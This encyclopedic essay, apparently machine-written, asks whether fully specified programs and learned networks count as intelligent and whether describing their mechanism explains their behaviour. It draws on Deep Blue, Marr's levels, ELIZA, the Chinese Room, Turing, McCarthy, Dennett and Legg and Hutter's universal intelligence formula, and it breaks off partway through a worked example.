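# Whether fully specified algorithms count as intelligent, and whether describing their mechanism explains what they do

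## Explicit programs, learned networks and levels of description

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Long division is one, and so is a routine for sorting names alphabetically. A computer system is fully specified when someone has a written record of every rule or number that determines its next step. Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists hold that a system with no hidden part is merely machinery, while others judge intelligence by what a system can do, whatever is inside it. They also disagree about whether the record explains the system's behaviour or only lists the operations that produce it. For decades, chess programs were the standard examples. Neural networks have made the disagreement harder to resolve, because the people who built a network can have a complete record of it and still be puzzled by what it does.

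### What there is to write down

An explicit program follows rules that people wrote for the task. For example, the programmer of a chess engine, a program that picks chess moves, writes rules for how the pieces move, how to compare two positions and which moves to examine first, and has some reason for each rule.

A learned network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by other numbers, adds up the products and one further number, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. A unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are called weights, or parameters, and are set by training. Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, compared a network to a box with millions of knobs. Training turns the knobs until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

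A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show how training adjusts a weight. Suppose the network outputs w × x, w starts at 1, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The network gives 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the error falls as w rises. The usual training rule, gradient descent, moves each weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, then to 2.92, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3. People wrote the rule for changing w and chose the example, and applying the rule to the example produced the 3 without anyone typing it in.

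A person might have any of three things in full: the rules for the task, the learning procedure or the trained weights. The programmer of a hand-written engine has the rules for the task. The makers of a learned network have the learning procedure (the arrangement of units, the data, the error to reduce and the update rule) and the trained weights, but they may have no statement of the rules for the task. The weights and the code that runs them determine what the network does next. If a chatbot picks its next word partly by a random draw, a full record of what determined that word must also include the draw.

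In the one-weight network, the 3 can be read directly as a rule. Weights cannot be read this way in a large language model, a network whose basic training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, or even in much smaller networks. *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, by Gyges, distinguishes what the makers of a model know from what they don't. They know the mathematics, the training method and the objective, because they had to write all of them as code, but they mostly do not know what training put into the weights. Nobody can work out from the training code which poem the finished model will write on request.

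The term "black box" tends to blur the difference between a network's weights and the rules for its task. The philosopher Chirimuuta objects that networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their architecture and workings. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a recorded talk, discusses why leading designers call their systems opaque even though nothing that goes on inside a network is hidden. Separating the weights from the rules resolves at least part of this puzzle, since the designers have the weights but lack the rules. Researchers disagree about whether designers can understand their networks without the rules, and Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that they can.

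Some programs combine explicit algorithms with learned networks. Many current chess engines, for example, use a search algorithm that people wrote and a learned network that scores the positions.

### A game tree, and Deep Blue

The classic procedure for a two-player game is minimax. Suppose that White has two possible moves, A and B, and that Black has two replies to each. Each of the four resulting positions has a score, and higher scores are better for White. Black's replies to A lead to positions worth 9 and 2, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 4 and 6.

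Minimax works backwards from these end positions, assuming that Black will pick whatever is worst for White. Move A is therefore worth min(9, 2) = 2, and move B is worth min(4, 6) = 4. White takes the larger, max(2, 4) = 4, and plays B. The 9 has no effect because Black would never allow it. The choice of B depends on the assumption about Black. A procedure that averaged over Black's replies would score A at 5.5 and B at 5, and would play A.

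The program does not need to read all four numbers. Once it has found that B is worth 4 and has read the 2 under A, it can drop A without reading the 9, because A can now be worth at most 2. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, finds a move as good as full minimax would, with less computation.

In noughts and crosses, a program can follow every line to the end of the game and score it as a win, a draw or a loss. The tree for chess is far too large for that, so a chess program has to stop somewhere and estimate, using a formula called an evaluation function. Schaeffer recounts that for decades game programs mostly used simple evaluation functions, which were weighted sums of easily identified features. A crude version for chess might count 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn, and subtract Black's total from White's. Programmers found that a little knowledge of this sort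 was very effective when they combined it with deep search.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, ran this procedure on an enormous scale. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a computer with 30 processors and 480 purpose-made chess chips. One processor searched the top of the tree and passed the positions it reached to the other processors, which searched a few levels further. The chips then searched the last levels and scored the positions they reached. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole machine averaged 126 million a second in the match's searches longer than a minute, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million.

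In three minutes, this search reached an average depth of 12.2 ply across the full width of the tree. A ply is a move by one side, so this is about six moves each. Some lines went much deeper. The designers knew that strong human players calculate further than any uniform search could reach, so they wrote rules to extend the search where one move forces another. Each forcing pair of moves adds credit to a line, and a line with enough credit is searched further.

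Deep Blue's evaluation function had over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 in the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996. They ranged from the value of a piece on a given square to king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. People chose these features and tuned their relative values with the help of software tools, and the team reported spending the vast majority of its time between the two matches on this work. It added several of the new features to address specific problems in the 1996 games or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue is thus a very clear case of an explicit program, because its chess knowledge can be traced to the people who put it there and sometimes to the game that prompted them to add it.

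### Marr's three levels

The most widely used vocabulary for describing such systems comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers. Marr (1982) argued in *Vision* that fully understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is a description of what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers and shops expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total. The middle level is a description of how the machine computes this, including a representation, such as decimal numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the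 same algorithm as the register, though the two are physically very different.

For a chess program, the task at the top level is to take a position and return a move that secures the best result available against the opponent's best play. This is the right task because in chess one side's gain is the other's loss. The algorithmic level covers how the program encodes the board, how deep it searches, where it extends the search and which features it scores. Deep Blue's implementation was C code on general-purpose processors for the upper part of the search tree and hard-wired circuits for the lower part, including an eight-by-eight array of logic that served as a silicon chessboard. Minimax doesn't require this hardware. Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays noughts and crosses without ever losing.

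Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, and their number is to some extent a matter of choice. Marr and Poggio had listed four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. Deep Blue shows some of the coupling, because its hardware, the bottom level, limited its algorithm, the middle one. Its evaluation function was built into the chips, so the team could adjust the value of a feature but could not add a new one after manufacture. Campbell and colleagues explain that they had to do without the new feature or make a substitute from existing ones.

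Marr also thought that the top level mattered most. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a feather makes no sense without aerodynamics. For learned networks, though, the main difficulty is at the middle level. The makers chose the training objective and have the weights, but they can know both without knowing which representations and procedure the network uses.

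Marr's example of numerals helps explain how a complete record can still obscure some facts. The number thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation and 100101 in binary. The two notations carry the same information, but powers of ten are easier to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary. Every representation makes some facts explicit and pushes others into the background. A file of weights makes each multiplication explicit, but not the procedure that the multiplications add up to, if there is one that a person could state.

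Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a trained network, working back from the finished system to the procedure it carries out. Gyges remarks that this is odd, since engineers normally reverse engineer what other people have made, and here they do it to their own product. In one common approach, researchers look for a pattern of activity inside the network that goes with something recognisable, such as a topic in a text. They then strengthen or weaken that pattern and check whether the output changes as it should if they have interpreted the pattern correctly. The goal is a mechanistic description, which is an account of the network's parts, what each one does and how they interact to produce the behaviour.

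### Tracing, predicting and explaining

"Knowing how it works" can mean several things, and a full record does not help equally with all of them.

It helps most with tracing, which is following a single computation step by step. Anyone can trace the four-position tree above in a minute. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need about four years to trace one second of Deep Blue's play at its average speed in the match. Time is the only obstacle, and the same is true for a learned network.

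Predicting a system's output means stating it before the system produces it. This sometimes requires no knowledge of the mechanism. A person who has seen a chess engine give the same reply to an opening a hundred times can guess its next reply. But even when the mechanism is known, one sometimes has to run the system to learn its output. Marr complained that in the artificial intelligence of his day, running a program was often the only way to find out whether it could handle a given case.

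Explaining a pattern of behaviour requires showing why the system acts in a certain way across many cases and what would make it act otherwise. In the earlier tree, suppose that the reply leading to the 4 is a knight move that attacks White's king and queen together. White must answer the check, and Black then takes the queen, leaving the position worth −5. A program that stops at two ply does not search far enough to find this, so it plays B and loses the queen. A search two ply deeper would have scored B at −5 and, if the other numbers held, chosen A. The depth at which the search stops explains the blunder. A trace of the game would show no mistake, since every minimum and maximum in it is correct. Search depth also explains many similar blunders, which chess programmers call the horizon effect, in programs that may share no code. The explanation can be tested, because this blunder should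 disappear if the program searches deeper. It belongs to Marr's middle level, and the makers of a learned network may have no description of their system at that level.

### Two questions

Whether a fully specified system is intelligent and whether its mechanism explains what it does are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other. People often treat them as one question, partly because of the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it or people understand how it works.

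Deep Blue's play is as well explained as any machine's. The journalist Oliver Whang, in a *New York Times Magazine* article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), found no mystery in the insides of such machines "even though they were, in a way, intelligent". A critic can accept the engineers' whole account and still deny that the machine was intelligent, perhaps because it could not learn from its own errors. Opinions on large language models divide in the same way, even among people who think nobody has yet explained how the models solve problems. Some may credit a model with intelligence because of the problems it solves. Others may see no intelligence in it, just as a storm can be hard to forecast without being intelligent. Drawing a conclusion about intelligence from an answer about explanation requires a further premise, for example that intelligence must involve something that no list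 of rules could contain.

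## The view that a fully explained program is not intelligent

People who deny that a fully explained program is intelligent usually think the explanation reveals something an onlooker could not see. It may show that the programmer supplied all the cleverness, or that the program gives sensible answers without understanding any of them. These are separate objections, and a program might be open to only one of them.

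### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace made the first complaint in 1843, about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an unbuilt mechanical computer designed to take its instructions from punched cards. She translated an article about it by the engineer Luigi Menabrea and added notes (Menabrea and Lovelace, *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*). In the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers and wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow mathematical analysis, but could not anticipate a mathematical truth.

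Lovelace meant that the method had to come from a person, not that people would know the results in advance. The same note contains a procedure for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many formulas, in which the Engine works out each number from the earlier ones. The first equation is −1/2 × 1/3 + B₁ = 0, so B₁ is 1/6. The next, in her odd-numbered labelling, is −1/2 × 3/5 + 2 × B₁ + B₃ = 0, so B₃ is 3/10 − 1/3, or −1/30. A person can write these equations down without knowing that the second number is negative. Lovelace also thought that people might give the Engine arbitrary invented formulas and get results they would never have thought of obtaining, though she expected little from this beyond philosophical amusement. She thought the Engine might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form.

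The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied a century later that Lovelace had no evidence from machines that learn, and that the Engine was in principle a universal computer. If any digital machine could originate something, the Engine could imitate that machine, given enough storage and speed. To a variant of her objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone, he answered that machines surprised him very often.

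Turing's argument that machines surprised him is the best-known part of his reply to Lovelace, but not the strongest. He admitted that the surprises came largely from his own hurried and slipshod calculations, so a more careful person would have been surprised less often by the same machine. He expected a critic to object that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding a man or a book surprising requires the same creative act. That answer puts machines level with books, which is not enough for his argument. Lovelace had also already allowed for unexpected results.

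Turing made two better points. The first was that people tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, so they see no merit in working them out. The Bernoulli procedure is a small example of how much work can remain after the rules are complete. The second concerned machines that a teacher trains by reward, punishment and instruction. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Turing thought it strange to insist that the machine could only do what people knew how to order.

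### Samuel's checkers program

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. The mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed IBM's checkers machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*. He explained that the simplest game-playing machine picks its moves with an evaluation function whose weights never change. A learning machine stops from time to time to go through the record of past games, calculates which weights correspond best to the games it won, and then plays on with those.

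Suppose, for example, that a program scores a position by its lead in pieces plus w times its lead in available moves, and that w starts at 0. One move puts the program one piece ahead but leaves it with four fewer available moves than its opponent. Another keeps the pieces even and leaves it with three more available moves. With w at 0, the moves score 1 and 0, so the program chooses the first. If the record of past games raises w to 0.5, the scores become −1 and 1.5, and it chooses the second. As with the 3 in the one-weight network, nobody chose the 0.5, and the programmer may not have suspected that the extra moves were worth more than the piece.

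According to Wiener, checkers programs of this kind became markedly better than their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, though they remained clumsy in the endgame. He thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights they arrived at. He therefore rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He still thought people could perhaps understand the elements of any machine they built sooner or later, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, too late to prevent any harm.

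Samuel, whose program had supplied the best evidence for this, disagreed. In a reply published in *Science* that September (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), he insisted that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines.

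Wiener and Samuel were largely addressing different questions. Wiener was talking about what a designer can foresee in time to act on it, and Samuel about where the machine's behaviour comes from. Both can be right about the 0.5, because it follows strictly from the programmer's rules and the recorded games, yet the programmer did not foresee it. They do disagree about originality, and so about whose skill the program's play shows.

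The program's skill at checkers cannot simply have been Samuel's own, because the program beat him. He knew how to build a player better than himself. But the loss alone proves little, since a program that applied his own rules of thumb faster and without lapses of attention might also have beaten him, using only his knowledge and the machine's speed. The learned weights are better evidence, because they may hold information about checkers that he did not have. Samuel did arrange for the program to collect that information, but a teacher who sets exercises also arranges for a pupil to learn, and people still give the pupil credit for what she learns. Turing had similarly asked whether anyone can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted.

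Samuel answers the comparison with a pupil in his remark about the will, which in his view a pupil has and a program lacks. His conclusion therefore depends on a belief about people that the checkers program does nothing to support. Someone who thinks that human choices also have entirely physical causes can accept his whole account of the program and reject the conclusion. Samuel could also have accepted that the program had the skill but denied that it was intelligent. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as a search for machine methods for problems that "now seem to require" human intelligence, a phrase that leaves open whether they ever required it.

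### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried instead that a program might lack an ability people saw in it. His 1966 paper *ELIZA* described a program that held typed conversations in English, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. Some users were very hard to convince that they had not been talking to a human.

ELIZA works from a script, which is a list of keywords with two kinds of rule attached to each. A decomposition rule is a template that splits a sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from those parts. Weizenbaum's paper gives the example input "You are very helpful". The program scans the sentence, finds the keyword "you" and replaces it with "I", which gives "I are very helpful". The first template for that keyword requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't fit. The second requires "I are" with anything before and after.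 It fits, and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". The template's first reassembly rule is the words "What makes you think I am" followed by part four, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the same template fits, the program uses the next reassembly rule, so that it does not repeat itself.

The rules would work just as well on nonsense. If a user typed "You are very triangular", the program would print "What makes you think I am very triangular?" When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints either a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or a reply based on something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions near the start that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend.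 ELIZA produced this seemingly insightful question by printing an altered copy of an earlier sentence containing "my", which it had stored for use when an input had no keyword.

Users' own assumptions helped the program seem to understand them. Weizenbaum observed that if someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. He chose the psychiatric setting because it let the program hold a conversation without stored facts about the world.

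Weizenbaum opened his paper on ELIZA with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". Once someone explains a program plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away" and it turns out to be a collection of easily understood procedures. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and starts to regard the program as a curio rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reconsider ELIZA in this way. Turing had noticed the same reaction in 1950 but had less sympathy with it. He remarked that when someone describes how a machine could do something, people tend to find the method "really rather base", whatever it is, because it must be mechanical.

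The reaction is fair in ELIZA's case, and Weizenbaum gave a reason for it that doesn't depend on the program having been explained. He held that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, and that keeping a conversation going is not enough. ELIZA discarded almost everything the user typed, so it had little to draw conclusions from. Weizenbaum suggested that a better program would notice when a man who had said he was not married later spoke of his wife, and would tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced.

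That better program would also consist of procedures that a reader could follow. By the standard of the opening paragraph, it would belong with the curios as soon as someone explained it, even if it did well on the test of understanding at the end. ELIZA fails both standards, but only the second identifies something ELIZA lacked. The paper presents the broader claim, that every explained program deserves the same treatment, only as a description of how observers react.

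### The Chinese Room

Weizenbaum illustrated how little ELIZA needed to understand by comparing it to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in a sentence and politely asks "How long have you been", followed by whatever sounds came next. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a similar person with a far better set of rules. He rejected the claim that a program understands a story if it can answer questions about it. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The kind of program Searle had in mind could correctly answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Weizenbaum's test, whether a program can draw conclusions, would therefore not have satisfied Searle.

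John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in, purely by their shapes. People outside regard the incoming batches as a story and some questions about it, and his outgoing symbols as answers. Even if the rules are so good, and Searle so quick with them, that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, he still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle argued that a computer does not understand Chinese by running the program either. He concluded that following rules for symbols is never enough for understanding what the symbols mean.

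The most common objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man in the room does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and nobody expects a single part of a brain to understand Chinese.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorizes the rulebook and the symbols and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but all he knows about the Chinese symbols is which shapes follow which. Searle asked what reason there could be, other than the quality of the answers, to believe that a second system inside the man understands Chinese, since the dispute was about whether good answers are enough.

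That last challenge is fair, but the step before it is weaker than it looks. Even if the whole system is inside the man, what is true of the system need not be true of him. Suppose he has memorized rules for chess in a code of meaningless symbols. He could beat a strong player by exchanging symbols with someone who moves the pieces in another building, and still say sincerely that he had no idea how to play chess. Yet good chess would be going on. Defenders of the systems reply think that understanding might work the same way. Searle thought it could not, because understanding requires that the symbols mean something to whoever or whatever is using them. The thought experiment illustrates that conviction but does not prove it to someone who does not share it. It does show that a person can follow rules correctly and lack the understanding that the results suggest.

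Searle's Chinese room argument does not depend on whether anyone can explain the rules. If he replaced the rulebook with the weights of a learned network and did the multiplications by hand, he would still understand no Chinese. The same would be true if no expert could explain the rulebook. Nor did Searle think that a known mechanism rules out a mind, since he regarded brains as machines that think. Knowledge of the mechanism does matter in his discussion of a robot that behaves just like a person. He agreed that people would naturally credit the robot with a mind if they knew nothing else about it, but he thought they would stop once they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. On this view, the explanation removes the evidence for a mind, but showing that the robot never had one requires a separate argument about programs.

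### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci gave explanation a more direct role in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They complained that judging machines by conversation encourages trickery, and that people who build programs for such contests know they are trying to fool the judges. They proposed a test in honour of Lovelace, who in their reading would credit a machine with a mind only if it originated something.

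A designer builds a system that produces an output, such as a story. The system passes the test if the output did not come from a chance hardware error, the system can repeat the process that produced it, and the designer cannot explain how the system produced it in terms of its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions. Anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources may take the designer's place. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a program called BRUTUS that wrote short stories, and it failed because they could explain how it produced them.

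This is a clear improvement on surprise as a criterion. A designer who, like Turing, was surprised only because of careless calculation would have to study the machine before giving it any credit. The idea behind the third condition is also sensible. With an explicit program like ELIZA, an explanation of a clever remark usually ends at a phrase or rule that somebody typed. If competent designers search honestly for the source of a story's plot and cannot find one, that is some reason to doubt that they supplied it.

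The test's result depends on the designers as well as the machine. One team might write a story program and be able to account for every sentence, while a second team tries millions of programs at random and finds exactly the same code without understanding it. The two programs print the same story by the same steps, but only the second passes. If the second team works out the explanation a year later, its program no longer passes, even though the code is unchanged. Bringsjord and his colleagues acknowledged that the test concerns a relation between a system, its output and what its designer knows. That relation may be useful evidence about where an idea came from. But if intelligence belongs to the machine, two identical machines must be equally intelligent, so passing the test cannot be the same thing as being intelligent.

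It is also easy to write an inscrutable program. Turing wrote a small one for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. Turing could have explained the program at once, so it would fail the test with him as H. This is the right result, because the program did nothing clever. But a stranger who saw only the numbers could not have explained it.

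Learned networks raise a further difficulty, because it is unclear what counts as explaining them. The makers of a small network that reads handwritten digits can trace how it reached the answer "7" but cannot state the procedure it follows. If a trace counts as an explanation, the network is not intelligent on this view, and neither is any other fully specified system, however remarkable its output, as long as its makers have the time and equipment to trace it. If an explanation must state the procedure, the network may well count as intelligent for reading a 7, though hardly anyone would call that originating something.

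In the checkers example, the programmer can explain exactly how w came to be 0.5. The rule compared the won games with the lost ones, and that value fitted them best. The program therefore fails the Lovelace Test, even though the programmer did not know the value beforehand or put it in. Whether designers can explain an idea afterwards is a poor guide to whether it came from them. It is more useful to compare the idea with what they knew and wrote down before the machine ran.

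## The view that intelligence is judged by performance

Those who judge intelligence by performance call a system intelligent if it can do what takes intelligence in a person, whatever is inside it and whether or not anyone understands it. They want to judge machines the way people judge one another, since people recognized intelligence in each other long before anyone knew that brains contain nerve cells. If an engineer publishes the full program of a machine that wins at chess, the machine still plays as well as it did before, so on this view it is just as intelligent.

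### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and in 1950 he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

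The interrogator judges only by the answers. Turing wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked, because they had built them largely by experiment. He then limited the game to digital computers, partly because allowing every technique might have let in a person grown from a single cell. Within that limit, the interrogator would judge a machine in the same way whether its builders knew everything about it or very little.

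The game is harder to pass by trickery than ELIZA's success might suggest, because the interrogator can ask follow-up questions. Turing compared it to an oral examination, which tests whether a pupil has understood something or only memorised it. In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. A few questions like these would have exposed ELIZA, but most of its users weren't examining it.

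Turing also believed that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He offered this figure as a prediction of progress, though people often treat it as a pass mark.

A machine could fail the imitation game and still be intelligent. Turing admitted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise think very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. To play well, a machine has to copy human weaknesses. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player pauses for about 30 seconds before adding 34957 to 70764 and giving 105621, which is 100 too low. He later explained that a machine would make arithmetical mistakes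 on purpose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, mention a human contestant whom judges took for a machine, one of them because the judge thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

### Programs that manipulate symbols

Other researchers measured intelligence by success at tasks in general, without requiring a machine to pass for human. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had worked on problem-solving programs for some twenty years, wrote in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that computer scientists measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations, difficulties and complexities of its task. They also proposed an answer to what kind of system can do this.

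A physical symbol system, as Newell and Simon defined it, contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. In a chess program, for example, a pattern in memory may designate the white queen, so that the program can use the pattern to find where the queen stands. Expressions can also designate processes that the system can carry out, such as listing the queen's legal moves.

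Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "sufficient" to mean that people could organize any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence, not that every computer already has it. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

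Newell and Simon wrote that programs are not black boxes, since researchers can examine their structure and relate it to their behaviour. They also denied that there is any single "intelligence principle" to find inside, just as biologists had found no "vital principle" that makes things alive. If they were right, completely explaining an intelligent program would not count against its intelligence.

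Newell and Simon judged whether a system was intelligent by what it achieved, but they also predicted what kind of mechanism every successful system would have. They presented this prediction as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Their evidence was a growing stock of programs that could handle particular tasks, psychological models of human problem solving, and the lack of any specific rival theory. The last of these has weakened since 1976, because learned networks now do many tasks that nobody has written symbolic rules for, and training sets their weights without anyone deciding what each one should designate. These networks run on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems, but that is not enough to satisfy the hypothesis, because Newell and Simon meant that the intelligent system itself works by manipulating symbols. If a network turned out not to do this at its algorithmic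 level, that would count against the hypothesis but not against judging intelligence by performance.

### Beliefs in a machine with a known program

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) defends the related practice of describing machines in mental terms. McCarthy argued that it is sometimes correct to say that a machine believes or wants something, and sometimes necessary in order to express what people know about its state. He considered such a description legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

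McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He attributed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not attribute to it any opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or say that it understood the concept of "too cold".

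McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. He still saw a modest benefit in ascribing them. Thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways, and the three beliefs describe what they have in common. Mental terms were more useful when the upstairs of his own house became too hot. The natural questions were whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; the downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck.

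John McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities was most straightforward for machines of known structure, but most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely. Anyone can check which physical state of a thermostat corresponds to each belief ascribed to it. Nobody can do this for a stranger, but guessing what the stranger believes is much more useful.

McCarthy also argued that ascribing beliefs to a program remains useful even to someone who has its complete listing. The listing does not show the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. Even a fast simulation covers only the cases that someone runs, whereas a description in terms of beliefs and goals may support general conclusions. For example, if a shared computer will not run a user's job, the person repairing it can ask whether the system believes that the user has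 already had a turn or has used up his quota, and can test these guesses with little knowledge of the code. A belief in this sense is a useful higher-level description, like a programmer's description of a search that does not mention transistors.

This theory is not purely behavioural, because McCarthy assigned beliefs to a machine's internal states. He pointed out that a belief may not show in behaviour, since he might think someone thick-headed and be too polite to say so. He proposed criteria for judging a whole set of assigned beliefs. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as new information arrives, and lead the machine to do what it believes will achieve its goals. The set should also contain no more beliefs than are needed to account for the behaviour, so a stone is assigned none. Many different mechanisms could meet these criteria, and knowing exactly how a mechanism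 works does not disqualify it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the state of its circuits, and someone taking the design stance works from what its program is supposed to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player that has information about the position and wants to win, and asks what that player would do. If Deep Blue could safely recapture a queen, a spectator could predict that it would, without following any of its search.

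For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires in the relevant sense when people can reliably predict its behavior by attributing them to it, even if an engineer could predict the same behavior from the program. Turing had suggested in 1948 that seeing intelligence in something depends partly on the observer. Dennett's stance is also something an observer adopts, but it succeeds only if the system behaves as the stance predicts.

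The chess program that looked only two ply ahead shows where the stance fails. A spectator who thought it wanted to win and could see a simple knight fork would not have expected it to lose its queen. To predict the blunder, the spectator needed to know how deep the program searched. Mental terms are often the best available way to predict a machine that works well, but people usually need to look at the mechanism to explain its characteristic mistakes.

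### A score across environments

Turing's game gives no scale that would cover an insect, a chess program and a person. Legg and Hutter set out to define one for any system that receives information and acts. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

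- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
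- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the total. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

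A miniature version has two environments and an agent with two buttons, up and down. The steady environment rewards every press of "up", with 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. The alternating environment rewards every press that differs from the one before, with 1/2 on the second press, 1/4 on the third and so on. The highest possible total reward is 1 in each environment. Suppose the shortest programs for the steady and alternating environments are 3 and 5 bits long, which gives the environments weights of 1/8 and 1/32.

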